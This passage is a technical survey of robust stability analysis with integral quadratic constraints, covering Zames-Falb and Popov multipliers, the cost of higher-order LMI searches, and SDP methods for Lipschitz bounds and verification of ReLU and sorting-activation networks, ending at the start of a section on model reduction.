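$$\hat v_1 = \frac{k}{s+1}\,\hat w_2, \qquad \hat v_2 = \frac{ks}{s+100}\,\hat w_1, \qquad w_i = \delta_i v_i .$$

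With the filters written as $a$ and $b$, the plant's condition on the weights $x_1$ and $x_2$ is that $x_1|a|^2 < x_2$ and $x_2|b|^2 < x_1$ at every frequency. Filter $a$ amplifies slow signals by up to $k$, and $b$ amplifies fast ones by up to $k$, so constant weights must satisfy both $k^2x_1 < x_2$ and $k^2x_2 < x_1$, which is possible only for $k$ below 1. If the weights may vary with frequency, $|ab| < 1$ at each frequency is enough. Since $|ab|$ peaks at $k^2/101$, where $\omega = 10$, the proof works for $k$ below $\sqrt{101} \approx 10.05$.

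Both limits are exact for the gains they cover. With fixed gains, the loop's natural modes $e^{st}$ satisfy $s^2 + (101 - k^2\delta_1\delta_2)s + 100 = 0$, and they decay exactly when $k^2\delta_1\delta_2 < 101$. If the gains can change, both can switch together between 1 and −1 very quickly. The first gain then turns a slow signal into a fast one, $b$ amplifies it by nearly $k$, and the second gain makes it slow again. As a result, $v_1$ approximately follows $\dot v_1 = (k^2-1)v_1$ and grows whenever $k$ exceeds 1.

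Many real parameters are neither fixed nor arbitrarily fast. Let $H$ be the filter $1/(s+p)$ and let $\delta(t)$ change at a rate of at most $r$. Differentiating both terms on the left gives

$$H(\delta v) - \delta\,(Hv) = -H(\dot\delta\, Hv) ,$$

and the right side is at most $r/p$ times as large as $Hv$. A slowly varying gain therefore obeys the filtered constraint up to a small error, which the analysis can include as one more uncertain part. Pfifer and Seiler likewise describe a varying delay by its maximum and its maximum rate of change, with a constant delay as the case of rate zero.

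### A fixed basis with free coefficients

A solver cannot search over all functions $x(\omega)$. The usual approach is to fix a list of filters,

$$\psi(s) = \Big(1,\ \frac{1}{s+p},\ \dots,\ \frac{1}{(s+p)^q}\Big)^{\!\top}, \qquad x(\omega) = \psi(j\omega)^{*}M\,\psi(j\omega) ,$$

and to leave the symmetric matrix $M$ free. The weight is linear in $M$, so the analysis is still an LMI. Requiring $M \succeq 0$ keeps $x$ nonnegative, and for a single scalar uncertainty this requirement excludes no nonnegative weight that the basis can produce. Veenman, Scherer and Köroglu, in *Robust stability and performance analysis based on integral quadratic constraints*, also describe multipliers through LMI constraints.

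The analyst chooses the pole $p$ and the order $q$ before the solver starts. With $q = 1$, every weight has the form $(\alpha + \beta\omega^2)/(p^2+\omega^2)$, which moves from one level at low frequencies to another at high frequencies, with the change centred around $p$. Higher orders allow more complicated shapes. Order 1 is enough for the ring of two filters. Setting $p = 1$, $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2$ to $101/(1+\omega^2)$ plus a tiny constant proves stability for any $k$ below 10.05.

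If the same time-invariant element appears in several channels, the weight can be a full matrix $X(j\omega)$ instead of a list of numbers. Pfifer and Seiler justify this by noting that such an element gives the same result whether one mixes the channels before or after it. The matrix $M$ then grows with the number of channels as well as with $q$.

### How the filters enlarge the Lyapunov matrix

The KYP lemma needs a state-space model of everything in the plant's frequency condition, including the filters. Each scalar uncertainty needs one chain of $q$ first-order filters for its input $v_i$ and another for its output $w_i$. Each chain has $q$ states, so each uncertainty adds $2q$. A plant with $n$ states and $k$ uncertainties therefore becomes an extended system with $N = n + 2kq$ states, whose Lyapunov matrix has $N(N+1)/2$ unknowns.

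Take a plant with 50 states and 10 scalar uncertainties, each with its own $M$:

| Order $q$ | States | Unknowns in the Lyapunov matrix | Unknowns in the multipliers | Relative cost of one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1,275 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 90 | 4,095 | 60 | 33 |
| 5 | 150 | 11,325 | 210 | 700 |

In the last column, the computation for an interior-point step is taken to grow as the cube of the number of unknowns, counting only those in the Lyapunov matrix. At order 5, the multipliers make up less than 2 percent of the unknowns. The memory needed to store the linear system for one step grows from about 13 megabytes to about 1 gigabyte.

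Part of this growth is avoidable. If the analysis concerns only stability and all filters share one pole, the filtered inputs $v_i$ are combinations of the plant's states and the filtered outputs $w_i$, so half of the filter states are redundant. Removing them leaves 100 states at order 5. The Lyapunov matrix then has 5,050 unknowns, and a step takes about 62 times as much computation as at order 0, instead of 700 times. The reduction is smaller for a gain bound, because each outside disturbance also reaches the filters and can add back up to $q$ states. Solvers for the KYP structure help further, but their reduced systems still have roughly one unknown per state and input, so they also grow with $q$.

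### Monotone nonlinearities

A saturating valve is not linear, so it does not act on each frequency separately. It does apply the same nondecreasing function $\varphi$ at all times, and this also leads to a frequency-dependent multiplier. Fetzer (2017), in *From classical absolute stability tests towards a comprehensive robustness analysis*, derives the discrete-time version from convexity. Let $F$ be the antiderivative of $\varphi$ with $F(0)=0$. Since $\varphi$ never decreases, $F$ is convex, and

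$$\varphi(x)(x-y) \ \ge\ F(x) - F(y) .$$

Set $x = v_t$ and $y = v_{t-i}$, and add up over all times $t$. The right side cancels, because both terms run through the same values. With $w_t = \varphi(v_t)$, this leaves

$$\sum_t w_t\,(v_t - v_{t-i}) \ \ge\ 0 \quad\text{for every shift } i .$$

The output is therefore at least as strongly correlated with the current input as with any earlier or later one. If $\varphi$ changed over time, $F$ would change with it and the terms would not cancel. Combining the shifts with weights $h_i \ge 0$ whose sum is below 1 gives the multiplier $1 - \sum_i h_iz^{-i}$, where $z^{-i}$ denotes a delay of $i$ steps. If $\varphi$ is odd ($\varphi(-x) = -\varphi(x)$), the weights can have either sign as long as their absolute values sum to less than 1. Control engineers call these Zames–Falb multipliers.

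The constraints on the weights are linear, so the search adapts easily to related problems. For example, *Multipliers for nonlinearities with monotone bounds* (2020) reuses existing Zames–Falb searches and changes only the constraints on the coefficients.

### How much higher order gains

Carrasco, Heath and colleagues (2018), in *Convex searches for discrete-time Zames–Falb multipliers*, searched over multipliers with shifts from $-n$ to $n$, for every $n$ from 1 to 100. They connected six known plants to a nonlinearity whose slope lies between 0 and $K$, and looked for the largest $K$ at which they could prove stability. These are their results when the nonlinearity need not be odd, with the best order in brackets:

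| Plant | Constant multiplier | $n=1$ | Best order | $n=100$ | Nyquist value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7934 | 12.9957 | 13.0284 (6) | 13.0280 | 36.1000 |
| 2 | 0.1984 | 0.7397 | 0.8015 (12) | 0.7948 | 2.7455 |
| 3 | 0.1379 | 0.3054 | 0.3120 (12) | 0.3113 | 0.3126 |
| 4 | 1.5312 | 2.5904 | 3.8240 (24) | 3.8234 | 7.9070 |
| 5 | 1.0273 | 2.4475 | 2.4475 (1) | 2.4475 | 2.4475 |
| 6 | 0.6510 | 0.9108 | 0.9115 (2) | 0.9115 | 1.0870 |

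The Nyquist value is the slope at which an ordinary linear gain would make the loop unstable, so no correct proof can certify a larger slope. On five of the six plants, order 1 came within 8 percent of the best result. On plant 4, it reached only about two thirds of the order 24 result.

The multipliers available at a higher order include all those available at a lower one, so in exact arithmetic raising the order could never worsen the result. In four of the rows the result gets slightly worse, which Carrasco and colleagues attribute to numerical error as the matrices grow. For plant 1, going from order 6 to order 100 increases the number of unknowns in the Lyapunov matrix from 36 to 5,253 and lowers the certified slope from 13.0284 to 13.0280. Carrasco and colleagues also report that computing time grew polynomially with the order and was longer for odd nonlinearities, where the search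 has twice as many multiplier variables.

Fetzer measured the same effect in continuous time. One of his examples has a three-state plant and three copies of an odd nonlinearity with slopes between 0 and 1. Constant multipliers that used only the sector bound (the bound on the ratio of output to input) could not prove any finite gain. With Zames–Falb multipliers and $p = 1$, the proved gain fell from 25.0 at order 0 to 11.25 at order 1, 7.98 at order 3 and 7.55 at order 5. The gain is 7.52 when the nonlinearity is identically zero, which the slope limits allow, so the bound at order 5 is at most 0.4 percent above the true worst case and higher orders could barely improve it. In another example, a quadratic Lyapunov function gave 170.15, while multipliers of orders 2 and 4 gave 6.92 and 6.86.

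Adding a different kind of constraint sometimes helps more than raising the multiplier's order. The Popov multiplier uses the fact that the integral of $\varphi(v)\,\dot v$ depends only on where $v$ starts and ends. The Yakubovich multiplier applies the slope limits to the derivatives, so that $\dot w$ lies between 0 and $K\dot v$. For a two-channel system, Fetzer combined both with the sector bound and certified slopes up to 0.73, using 89 unknowns. Without the Yakubovich multiplier, he needed a Zames–Falb multiplier of order at least 7 and at least 898 unknowns to reach the same slope. In a four-channel example, raising the Zames–Falb order from 1 to 5 left the certified limit at 3.30, but adding a Popov multiplier at order 1 raised it to 9.48.

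### What convergence guarantees

Both parameterizations converge as their order grows. Carrasco and colleagues prove that if any Zames–Falb multiplier with constant coefficients certifies a discrete-time loop, then one with finitely many shifts does too. The original multiplier satisfies the condition with some margin, and the total weight on shifts beyond a cutoff shrinks to zero as the cutoff grows, so one can drop the longest shifts without using up the margin. Fetzer proves the continuous-time counterpart for any fixed pole by approximating any nonnegative weighting of the shifts with polynomials times $e^{-pt}$. Neither theorem gives the required order in advance, and a loop close to its limit leaves less margin for the approximation.

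These theorems guarantee convergence to the best bound that this class of multipliers can prove, which may be lower than the true limit. For plant 1, the best certified slope is 13.03 and the Nyquist value is 36.1. The true limit lies between them, because in discrete time a nonlinearity whose slopes stay below the Nyquist value can destabilize even a second-order plant. Carrasco and colleagues mention a conjecture that whenever no Zames–Falb multiplier exists, some permitted nonlinearity destabilizes the loop. If the conjecture is true, the certified values are nearly exact, but nobody had proved it when they wrote.

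Van Scoy and Lessard (2019), in *Integral Quadratic Constraints*, study a linear system whose signals satisfy a fixed, finite list of IQCs. When the best convergence rate that the LMI can prove is exactly 1, the borderline of stability, they construct a trajectory that satisfies every constraint and does not converge to zero. The construction needs a technical condition that is NP-hard to check in general. When the construction succeeds, no better solver or Lyapunov matrix could improve the result, so the remaining conservatism must come from the constraints.

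### Choosing the poles

The pole has to be fixed beforehand because it would otherwise multiply the unknowns in $M$ and make the problem nonconvex. Fetzer argues from his theorem that the analyst does not need to search over $p$. At a low order, however, the choice matters a great deal. In an example with three nonlinearities and order 1, he certified a sector limit of 22 with $p = 1$, 40 with $p = 10$, 160 with $p = 100$ and 407 with $p = 10{,}000$. The sector and Popov multipliers together gave 434. A Popov multiplier behaves like an order-1 Zames–Falb multiplier with its pole at infinity, so increasing $p$ brings the order-1 multiplier closer to it.

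Raising the order instead adds unknowns and also makes the problem harder to solve numerically. At frequencies well below $p$, the filters $1/(s+p)^i$ differ by little more than a constant factor, so their coefficients are hard to determine separately. Carrasco and colleagues note that continuous-time searches of this type become ill-conditioned at high order.

Using several poles at once is a compromise. Fetzer combined an order-6 basis at $p = 3$ with an order-1 basis at $p = 10$ and added sector and Popov multipliers. This certified a slope of 3,510 for a fourth-order plant on which an earlier search had reached 91. Carrasco and colleagues reached 360 on the same plant with only three delays, which they found by discretizing the plant and choosing the sampling time by hand. Their method was unreliable on other plants. On one, it certified 28.6, 768 or 147 depending on the sampling time,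 while other methods exceeded 10,000.

Another family of methods lets the solver choose the poles by treating the multiplier's state-space matrices as unknowns. A change of variables turns the problem into LMIs once the analyst fixes one more scalar, which requires a line search. These methods work only for odd nonlinearities, replace the limit on the total weight with a stricter condition, and require the analyst to decide beforehand whether the multiplier uses past or future inputs. In the discrete-time version that Carrasco and colleagues tested on plant 1, a multiplier using past inputs certified 12.44 and one using future inputs certified only 1.50, while their finite-shift search for odd nonlinearities certified about 13.5. Fetzer found a larger gap on his two-channel system, where a pole search of this kind certified 0.26 and a fixed pole with order 8 certified 0.73.

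### Checking on a grid of frequencies

A frequency grid avoids the Lyapunov matrix. At a single frequency, the plant is a matrix of complex numbers, and the condition is an LMI whose only unknowns are the multipliers. For the 50-state example at order 5, a grid of 200 frequencies gives 200 small constraints that share 210 unknowns. If the uncertainties are time-invariant, the weights at different frequencies are independent, so one can drop the basis and solve 200 separate problems with 10 unknowns each. Zames–Falb multipliers do not allow this, because the limit on the sum of the weights links all frequencies.

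A frequency grid gives no guarantee between its points. For example, a resonance at 10 radians per second with a damping ratio of 0.001 has a peak gain of 500. Near that frequency, a grid with 100 points per decade has a spacing of about 0.23 radians per second, more than ten times the width of the peak. If the resonance falls midway between two points, the largest gain on the grid is about 43. Carrasco and colleagues warn that multiplier searches based on frequency sweeps can be unreliable for some plants.

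An analyst can fix this by checking the condition at all frequencies after solving on the grid. With the multipliers fixed, this check doesn't require an SDP. If the basis also defines the multipliers between grid points, the condition's matrix is singular at frequency $\omega$ exactly when $j\omega$ is an eigenvalue of a second matrix, which has two rows for each state of the extended system. For the 50-state example at order 5, this second matrix has at most 300 rows. If it has no purely imaginary eigenvalues and the condition holds at one frequency, the condition holds at all frequencies. Otherwise, the imaginary eigenvalues mark the edges of the bands where the condition fails. The analyst adds a frequency from each of these bands to the grid and solves again, as in the outer-approximation and cutting-plane methods for KYP problems.

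The Lyapunov matrix is needed only at the end, and solving one Riccati equation, a quadratic equation for a matrix, recovers it. Buch and Seiler use the finite-time version of this connection, in which a known system meets a gain bound over a given interval only if the solution of a Riccati differential equation, integrated backward from the end of the interval, stays bounded. Recovering the matrix is worth the extra step because rounding can move an eigenvalue off the imaginary axis and hide a violation, whereas anyone can check the finished LMI directly.

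## From diagonal multipliers to exact descriptions of ReLU

A neuron has no memory, so letting its multiplier vary with frequency gains nothing. Descriptions of a network's activations can still range in completeness from one multiplier for a whole layer to every quadratic inequality that ReLU satisfies.

### One multiplier per layer or per neuron

Fazlyab and colleagues published LipSDP in three versions. LipSDP-Layer has one multiplier for each layer, LipSDP-Neuron has one for each neuron, and LipSDP-Network adds one for every pair of neurons. With $n$ hidden neurons in $\ell$ layers, these versions have $\ell$, $n$ and $n(n+1)/2$ multipliers. They timed the first two on a 9-core machine with 16 gigabytes of memory:

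| Network | LipSDP-Neuron (s) | LipSDP-Layer (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hidden layer, 500 neurons | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| 1 hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 27.9 | 17.9 |
| 1 hidden layer, 3,000 neurons | 734.6 | 473.3 |
| 500 hidden layers of 100 neurons, in 5-layer pieces | 707.6 | 216.5 |

Removing 2,999 of the 3,000 multipliers saves only about a third of the time, because the solver must still handle a matrix with more than 3,000 rows. From 500 to 3,000 neurons, LipSDP-Neuron's time grew about 140-fold. That is closer to $n^3$ than to the general estimate of $n^4$, presumably because each multiplier affects only a small part of the matrix. The last network, with 50,000 hidden neurons, took no longer than a single layer of 3,000, but its bound is a product of 100 separate bounds and loses accuracy at every cut.

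On digit classifiers with five hidden layers, Fazlyab and colleagues found that LipSDP-Neuron gave tighter bounds than two earlier methods. They also judged its bounds close to the true Lipschitz constant, because they were close to the norm of the product of all the weight matrices, which they treated as a lower limit on that constant. But this norm can exceed the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $x$, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, yet its weight matrices multiply to 2. The norm is a lower limit only for bounds that ignore biases, since these must hold for every choice of biases, including one that switches every neuron on at once. The comparison therefore shows that LipSDP-Neuron's bounds are only slightly looser than the best bounds that ignore biases.

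### Why coupling neurons failed

LipSDP-Network starts from a true statement about one activation function $\varphi$ with slopes between 0 and 1, evaluated at two inputs:

$$\big(\varphi(x_i)-\varphi(x_j)\big)\Big((x_i-x_j)-\big(\varphi(x_i)-\varphi(x_j)\big)\Big) \ge 0 .$$

This holds for any two neurons in the same run of a network, and it is closely related to the Zames–Falb constraints, with two neurons in place of two moments in time. But a Lipschitz bound compares two runs. If neuron $i$'s input changes by $p_i$ and its output by $q_i$ between the runs, LipSDP-Network assumes that

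$$(q_i-q_j)\big((p_i-p_j)-(q_i-q_j)\big) \ge 0 .$$

This is false because neurons at different operating points respond differently to the same change. If both inputs rise by 1 while the first neuron is on and the second stays off, the left side is $1\cdot(0-1) = -1$.

*Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020) showed the error with a network whose graph resembles a cosine, for which the coupled program certifies an arbitrarily small bound. The same happens with $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and has Lipschitz constant 1. The inputs to both neurons change by the same amount, so the false constraint reduces to $-(q_1-q_2)^2 \ge 0$, which forces $q_1-q_2$ to be zero. Since $q_1-q_2$ is also the change in the output, the program certifies any positive number as a bound.

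Without the coupling, LipSDP's diagonal multipliers give a bound of exactly 1 in this example. Fazlyab and colleagues had also timed the coupled version on a layer of 100 neurons. The computing time grew quadratically with the number of coupled pairs, but the bounds from those runs are not valid certificates.

Valid constraints on pairs do exist. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations*, derived this one:

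$$(p_i-p_j)^2 + 2q_iq_j \ge 0 .$$

If the two inputs move in the same direction, so do the outputs, and both terms are nonnegative. If the inputs move in opposite directions, $q_iq_j$ is at least $p_ip_j$, so the left side is at least $p_i^2+p_j^2$.

### Every quadratic constraint that ReLU satisfies

Vahedi Noori and colleagues then went further and characterized all the quadratic constraints that a layer of ReLUs satisfies. Let $\Phi$ apply ReLU to each entry of a vector $v$ of length $n$. A symmetric matrix $M$ gives a valid constraint if

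$$\begin{bmatrix} v \\ \Phi(v)\end{bmatrix}^{\!\top} M \begin{bmatrix} v \\ \Phi(v)\end{bmatrix} \ge 0 \quad\text{for every } v .$$

To test a given $M$, we fix which neurons are on. Let $D$ be the diagonal matrix with entry 1 for each neuron that is on and −1 for each that is off, and let $u$ be the vector of absolute values of the entries of $v$. Then $v = Du$ and $\Phi(v) = \tfrac12(I+D)u$. Both are linear in $u$, so the expression becomes $u^\top M_D u$ for some matrix $M_D$, and it must be nonnegative for every $u$ with nonnegative entries.

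A matrix with that property is called copositive, which is a weaker requirement than being positive semidefinite. For example, the matrix with rows $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ has the quadratic form $2u_1u_2$, which is negative when the entries of $u$ have opposite signs but never when both are nonnegative. $M$ is valid exactly when $M_D$ is copositive for all $2^n$ on–off patterns.

The resulting set is complete, meaning that it contains every valid quadratic constraint. Vahedi Noori and colleagues prove that only two functions satisfy all of these constraints, ReLU and its mirror image $-\mathrm{ReLU}(-v)$. Quadratic constraints cannot rule out the mirror image, because reversing the signs of all inputs and outputs leaves the value of a quadratic expression unchanged.

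The number of conditions doubles with each neuron, and checking even one of them requires deciding whether a matrix is copositive, which is co-NP-complete. The usual substitute is to check whether the matrix is the sum of a positive semidefinite matrix and a matrix with no negative entries. Such a sum is always copositive. Every copositive matrix up to size 4 can be written this way, but at every size from 5 up, some cannot.

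For Lipschitz bounds, each of the two runs has its own on–off pattern, so there are $4^n$ conditions on matrices of size $2n$. Vahedi Noori and colleagues tried this on a network with three hidden neurons. The diagonal multipliers gave a bound of 1.2528 in 0.3 seconds, and adding the new pair constraint did not change the bound. The complete set, with the substitute test for copositivity, gave 1.1817 in 3.6 seconds. Ten million random pairs of inputs reached the same value, so the bound is exact to the digits reported.

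Here the complete set removed a 6 percent excess but took twelve times the computation. A much simpler method, switching the three neurons on and off in all eight combinations and taking the largest slope, gives the same value, 1.1817. In general, no constraint on increments can bring the bound below the worst case over independent slopes, because each neuron's output can change by any amount between 0 and its input change. Enumeration finds that worst case in $2^n$ steps, while the complete set needs $4^n$ matrix conditions. Kuang and colleagues list other exact methods, such as mixed-integer programming and branch-and-bound, which also take exponential time.

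The complete set is more useful in a feedback loop, where the on–off pattern can change at every time step, so checking a finite list of patterns is not enough. Vahedi Noori and colleagues connected four ReLUs to a linear system with four states and scaled up the signal that the ReLUs feed back. They compared the complete set with a smaller one built from the facts that a ReLU's output is at least zero, is at least its input, and equals one of the two. They could prove stability up to a scale of 0.699 with the smaller set and about 1.10 with the complete set. Computing gain bounds at 20 scales took 17.5 seconds with the smaller set and 22.1 seconds with the complete one. Adding Zames–Falb constraints to the smaller set would not have helped, because the smaller set already implies them.

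### What treating neurons separately loses

A Lipschitz bound has to hold for all inputs. Verification asks a narrower question: whether the output stays within given limits for all inputs in a given region. Biases now matter, and each neuron's input $x$ has a known range from $l$ to $u$. If the range includes both signs, the tightest convex description of $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is a triangle:

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge x, \qquad y \le \frac{u\,(x-l)}{u-l} .$$

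Many fast verifiers use this triangle or a looser relaxation. Salman and colleagues (2019) placed these methods in a common framework that relaxes the network layer by layer, and showed that even the best relaxation within it leaves a gap. *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (Brown, Schmerling and colleagues, 2022) cites this limit.

Two neurons are enough to produce a gap between the triangle bound and the true maximum. Let $y_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ and $y_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, with $x_1$ and $x_2$ between −1 and 1. The largest possible value of $y_1+y_2$ is 2, but at $x_1=1$, $x_2=0$ the triangles allow each output to be 1.5, for a total of 3. The first neuron reaches 1.5 only as an average, with three quarters of the weight on an input of 2 and one quarter on an input of −2. An input of 2 requires $x_1=x_2=1$, which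 makes the second neuron's input 0, but the triangles don't include this constraint because they bound each neuron separately.

The moment relaxation includes products of different neurons' values, and its bound here is $1+\sqrt2 \approx 2.41$. This removes more than half of the excess, but some remains even with a single hidden layer. Richard Zhang (2020) proved that the relaxation is exact for one hidden layer under mild assumptions, and usually loose for several, but his theorem concerns a least-squares version of the attack problem. The two-neuron example maximizes a sum, so it does not contradict his result.

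### Completely positive matrices

Brown and colleagues worked out which constraints would make the relaxation exact. They represent each neuron by two nonnegative numbers, its output $\lambda^+$ and the amount $\lambda^-$ by which the output exceeds the input. ReLU is then the condition $\lambda^+\lambda^- = 0$. As in the moment relaxation, a matrix $X$ stands for all products of the unknowns. Any positive semidefinite $X$ is a sum of terms $xx^\top$, so one can read it as a mixture of candidate runs of the network. The relaxation is exact if every candidate is a run the network can actually produce.

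To make every candidate in the mixture satisfy a linear equation, such as the one connecting two layers, it is enough to impose the equation and its square on the mixture. Together, these constraints leave no spread around the required value. This works for any positive semidefinite matrix.

ReLU is more difficult because the program can only require that the products $\lambda^+\lambda^-$ sum to zero over all candidates. If entries can be negative, one candidate's product of 1 can cancel another's product of −1, even though neither candidate is a valid ReLU. If all entries are nonnegative, no products can cancel, so each must be zero.

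A matrix is completely positive if it is a sum of terms $xx^\top$ with nonnegative $x$. Brown and colleagues express the verification problem exactly as optimization over these matrices under linear constraints. All the difficulty then lies in the requirement of complete positivity, which is NP-hard even to test. Their description is the dual of the one by Vahedi Noori and colleagues, who search for multipliers rather than the worst case and therefore use copositive matrices.

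The doubly non-negative relaxation requires only that $X$ be positive semidefinite and have no negative entries. Every completely positive matrix meets these conditions, and up to size $4 \times 4$ no other matrix does. The relaxation's bound therefore lies between the exact value and the bound from an SDP with the same linear constraints but no sign constraints on the entries of $X$.

Brown and colleagues tested the doubly non-negative relaxation on 100 random networks with two inputs, ten hidden neurons and one output, and it was often exact. Without the sign condition on $X$, the relative error ranged from 243 to 51,000, and without the squared layer equations it ranged from 63 to 40,000. Earlier SDPs lack some of these constraints but partly compensate with precomputed bounds on each neuron. Their errors were much smaller than those of the two weakened versions, but their median error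 was still orders of magnitude above that of the doubly non-negative relaxation. The first of these earlier SDPs, by Raghunathan and colleagues (2018), was never exact.

In *(DNN)²* (August 2026), Zhang, Papalia and colleagues extended these tests by varying the width of a single hidden layer and, separately, the number of four-neuron hidden layers, with 100 random networks per configuration. The ordinary SDP became looser as the networks grew wider or deeper. The doubly non-negative relaxation was exact in all but two instances. They also tried a low-rank factorization that avoids storing the full matrix, and it found the relaxation's optimum in 84 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the configuration.

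These results cover only small networks with random weights. Zhang and colleagues point out that whether the relaxation stays exact on larger, trained networks is an open question. The computation it requires makes this hard to investigate. In a separate timing test, they used a network with $k$ inputs, $k$ outputs and $k$ hidden layers of $k$ neurons each, with every weight equal to 1 and only one permitted input vector. The interior-point solver ran out of memory at $k = 11$, or 121 hidden neurons.

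So few neurons are enough because each one adds two rows to $X$. The matrix therefore has nearly 300 rows and more than 40,000 distinct entries, each with its own sign condition. If a solver treats these as separate unknowns or constraints, the linear system it solves at each step takes over 10 gigabytes of memory.

### Activations that sort

ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid act on one neuron at a time, but some newer activations act on groups. MaxMin puts two numbers in order, larger first. GroupSort sorts a group of any size. The Householder activation reflects a vector across a plane if the vector lies on one side, and leaves it unchanged otherwise. All three preserve the length of gradients, which makes them popular in networks designed to have a small Lipschitz constant. LipSDP does not apply to them directly, because a single output can depend on several inputs.

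MaxMin can be written with ReLUs, since $\max(x_1,x_2) = x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, and LipSDP applies to that form. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (Pauli, Havens and colleagues, 2024) shows that LipSDP then gives a bound of $\sqrt2$ on MaxMin's Lipschitz constant, although the true constant is 1.

They replace the slope constraint with two properties of sorting: it never increases the distance between two vectors, and it preserves the sum of the entries. With $p$ and $q$ now standing for the vectors of input and output changes in one group, and $\mathbf 1$ for the vector of ones, a version of the constraint is

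$$\lambda\big(\|p\|^2-\|q\|^2\big) + \gamma\big((\mathbf 1^\top p)^2-(\mathbf 1^\top q)^2\big) \ge 0 .$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ must be nonnegative, but $\gamma$ can have either sign because the expression it multiplies is always zero. For MaxMin, there are as many multipliers as neurons, the same number as in LipSDP-Neuron. Householder activations satisfy a similar constraint.

Pauli and colleagues compared the bounds on MaxMin networks trained on MNIST. These are some of their results for Euclidean distance:

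| Layers, neurons per layer | Largest sampled slope | Sorting constraint | ReLU rewriting | Product bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 16 | 21.0 | 22.6 | 23.9 | 23.5 |
| 5, 64 | 232 | 387 | 623 | 521 |
| 8, 64 | 258 | 722 | 1,684 | 1,241 |
| 18, 128 | 536 | 24,271 | – | 74,167 |

The sorting constraint gives the lowest bound in all four rows, whether it is compared with both other methods or only with the product bound. The ReLU rewriting is worse than the product bound in the first three rows because it overstates each MaxMin layer and the error accumulates with depth. An SDP over the whole network can therefore give a worse bound than the simplest method if it describes the activation poorly. On the eight-layer network with 64 neurons per layer, the sorting constraint was also faster, taking 116 seconds compared with 1,426 for the ReLU rewriting.

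The sorting constraint does not always give the lower bound. When Pauli and colleagues measured input changes by their largest coordinate, the ReLU rewriting gave slightly lower bounds on two of the two-layer networks, in one case 1,033 instead of 1,059. At 18 layers, the sorting constraint's bound is still 45 times the largest sampled slope, although sampling may have missed the true maximum.

A complete description can take much less computation for these activations than for ReLU. Vahedi Noori and colleagues prove that a matrix gives a valid constraint for one Householder group exactly when two matrices are positive semidefinite, so no copositivity condition is needed. This works because the activation is linear on each side of its plane, and a quadratic expression that is nonnegative on one side is nonnegative everywhere, since $v$ and $-v$ give the same value. They expect a similar construction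 to work for several groups but have not proved it. Each extra group also doubles the number of linear pieces. Their result covers only single runs, whereas a Lipschitz bound needs constraints on increments.

### What each step costs

The descriptions of ReLU differ enormously in size. For a network with 100 hidden neurons in ten layers, leaving out inputs and outputs, the counts are:

| Description | Size of the search |
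|---|---|
| One multiplier per layer | 10 multipliers |
| One multiplier per neuron | 100 multipliers |
| Valid pair constraints added | 5,050 multipliers |
| Complete set for increments | about $10^{60}$ copositivity conditions |
| Doubly non-negative relaxation | a 201-row matrix with 20,301 sign conditions |

For Lipschitz bounds, moving from one multiplier per layer to one per neuron tightens the bound most relative to the computation it adds. In the timings by Fazlyab and colleagues, it took 1.5 to 3.3 times as long on the larger networks. The next step, adding pair constraints, has not yet shown a benefit, since it left the only published bound unchanged. The complete set is impractical for more than a handful of neurons. For networks with one hidden layer and one output, the guarantee by Wang and colleagues already limits how much a better description of ReLU could improve the bound.

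In verification, the sign conditions help far more. On small random networks they usually close the gap entirely, while the ordinary SDP leaves a large one. But they raise the number of constraints from a few per neuron to one for every pair of variables, which limits a general-purpose interior-point solver to roughly a hundred neurons.

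## Reducing the plant before the analysis

The number of plant states determines the size of the Lyapunov matrix, but many of those states may hardly affect the signals that reach the uncertain parts. Replacing the plant with a smaller model can therefore avoid almost all of the computation, provided the certificate also covers the difference between the two models.

### Balanced truncation

Take a stable plant $\dot x = Ax + Bw$, $v = Cx$ with $n$ states. Balanced truncation is a standard way of deciding which states to drop. It starts with two matrices called Gramians, which solve the linear equations

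$$AP + PA^\top + BB^\top = 0, \qquad A^\top Q + QA + C^\top C = 0 .$$

The controllability Gramian $P$ measures how hard a state is to reach, since driving the plant from rest to $x$ takes input energy of at least $x^\top P^{-1}x$. The observability Gramian $Q$ measures how strongly a state affects the output. If the plant starts at $x$ and receives no input, its output energy is $x^\top Qx$.

Neither Gramian alone is enough to rank the states, because a state can be easy to reach but barely affect the output, or the reverse. The ranking therefore uses the Hankel singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_n$, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues of $PQ$ and do not depend on the choice of coordinates. In balanced coordinates, both Gramians are diagonal with these values as entries. Reaching a unit state along coordinate $i$ then takes input energy $1/\sigma_i$, and that state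 produces output energy $\sigma_i$. If $\sigma_i = 0.001$, the output energy is a millionth of the input energy.

To keep $r$ states, factor the Gramians as $P = RR^\top$ and $Q = SS^\top$ and compute the singular value decomposition $S^\top R = U\Sigma V^\top$. Let $U_r$ and $V_r$ be the first $r$ columns of $U$ and $V$, and $\Sigma_r$ the corresponding block of $\Sigma$. The reduced model is

$$A_r = W^\top AT,\quad B_r = W^\top B,\quad C_r = CT, \qquad T = RV_r\Sigma_r^{-1/2},\quad W = SU_r\Sigma_r^{-1/2} .$$

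Pernebo and Silverman proved that this model is stable if the cut falls between two different singular values. Enns and Glover independently proved the error bound

$$\|G - G_r\|_\infty \;\le\; 2(\sigma_{r+1} + \dots + \sigma_n) ,$$

where the norm is the largest gain at any frequency and repeated values count only once. Andersson (1999), in *On Simplification of Models with Uncertainty*, traces this history. He also describes Glover's alternative, optimal Hankel-norm approximation, which halves the bound if one adds a suitable direct connection from input to output.

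### A certificate for the wrong plant

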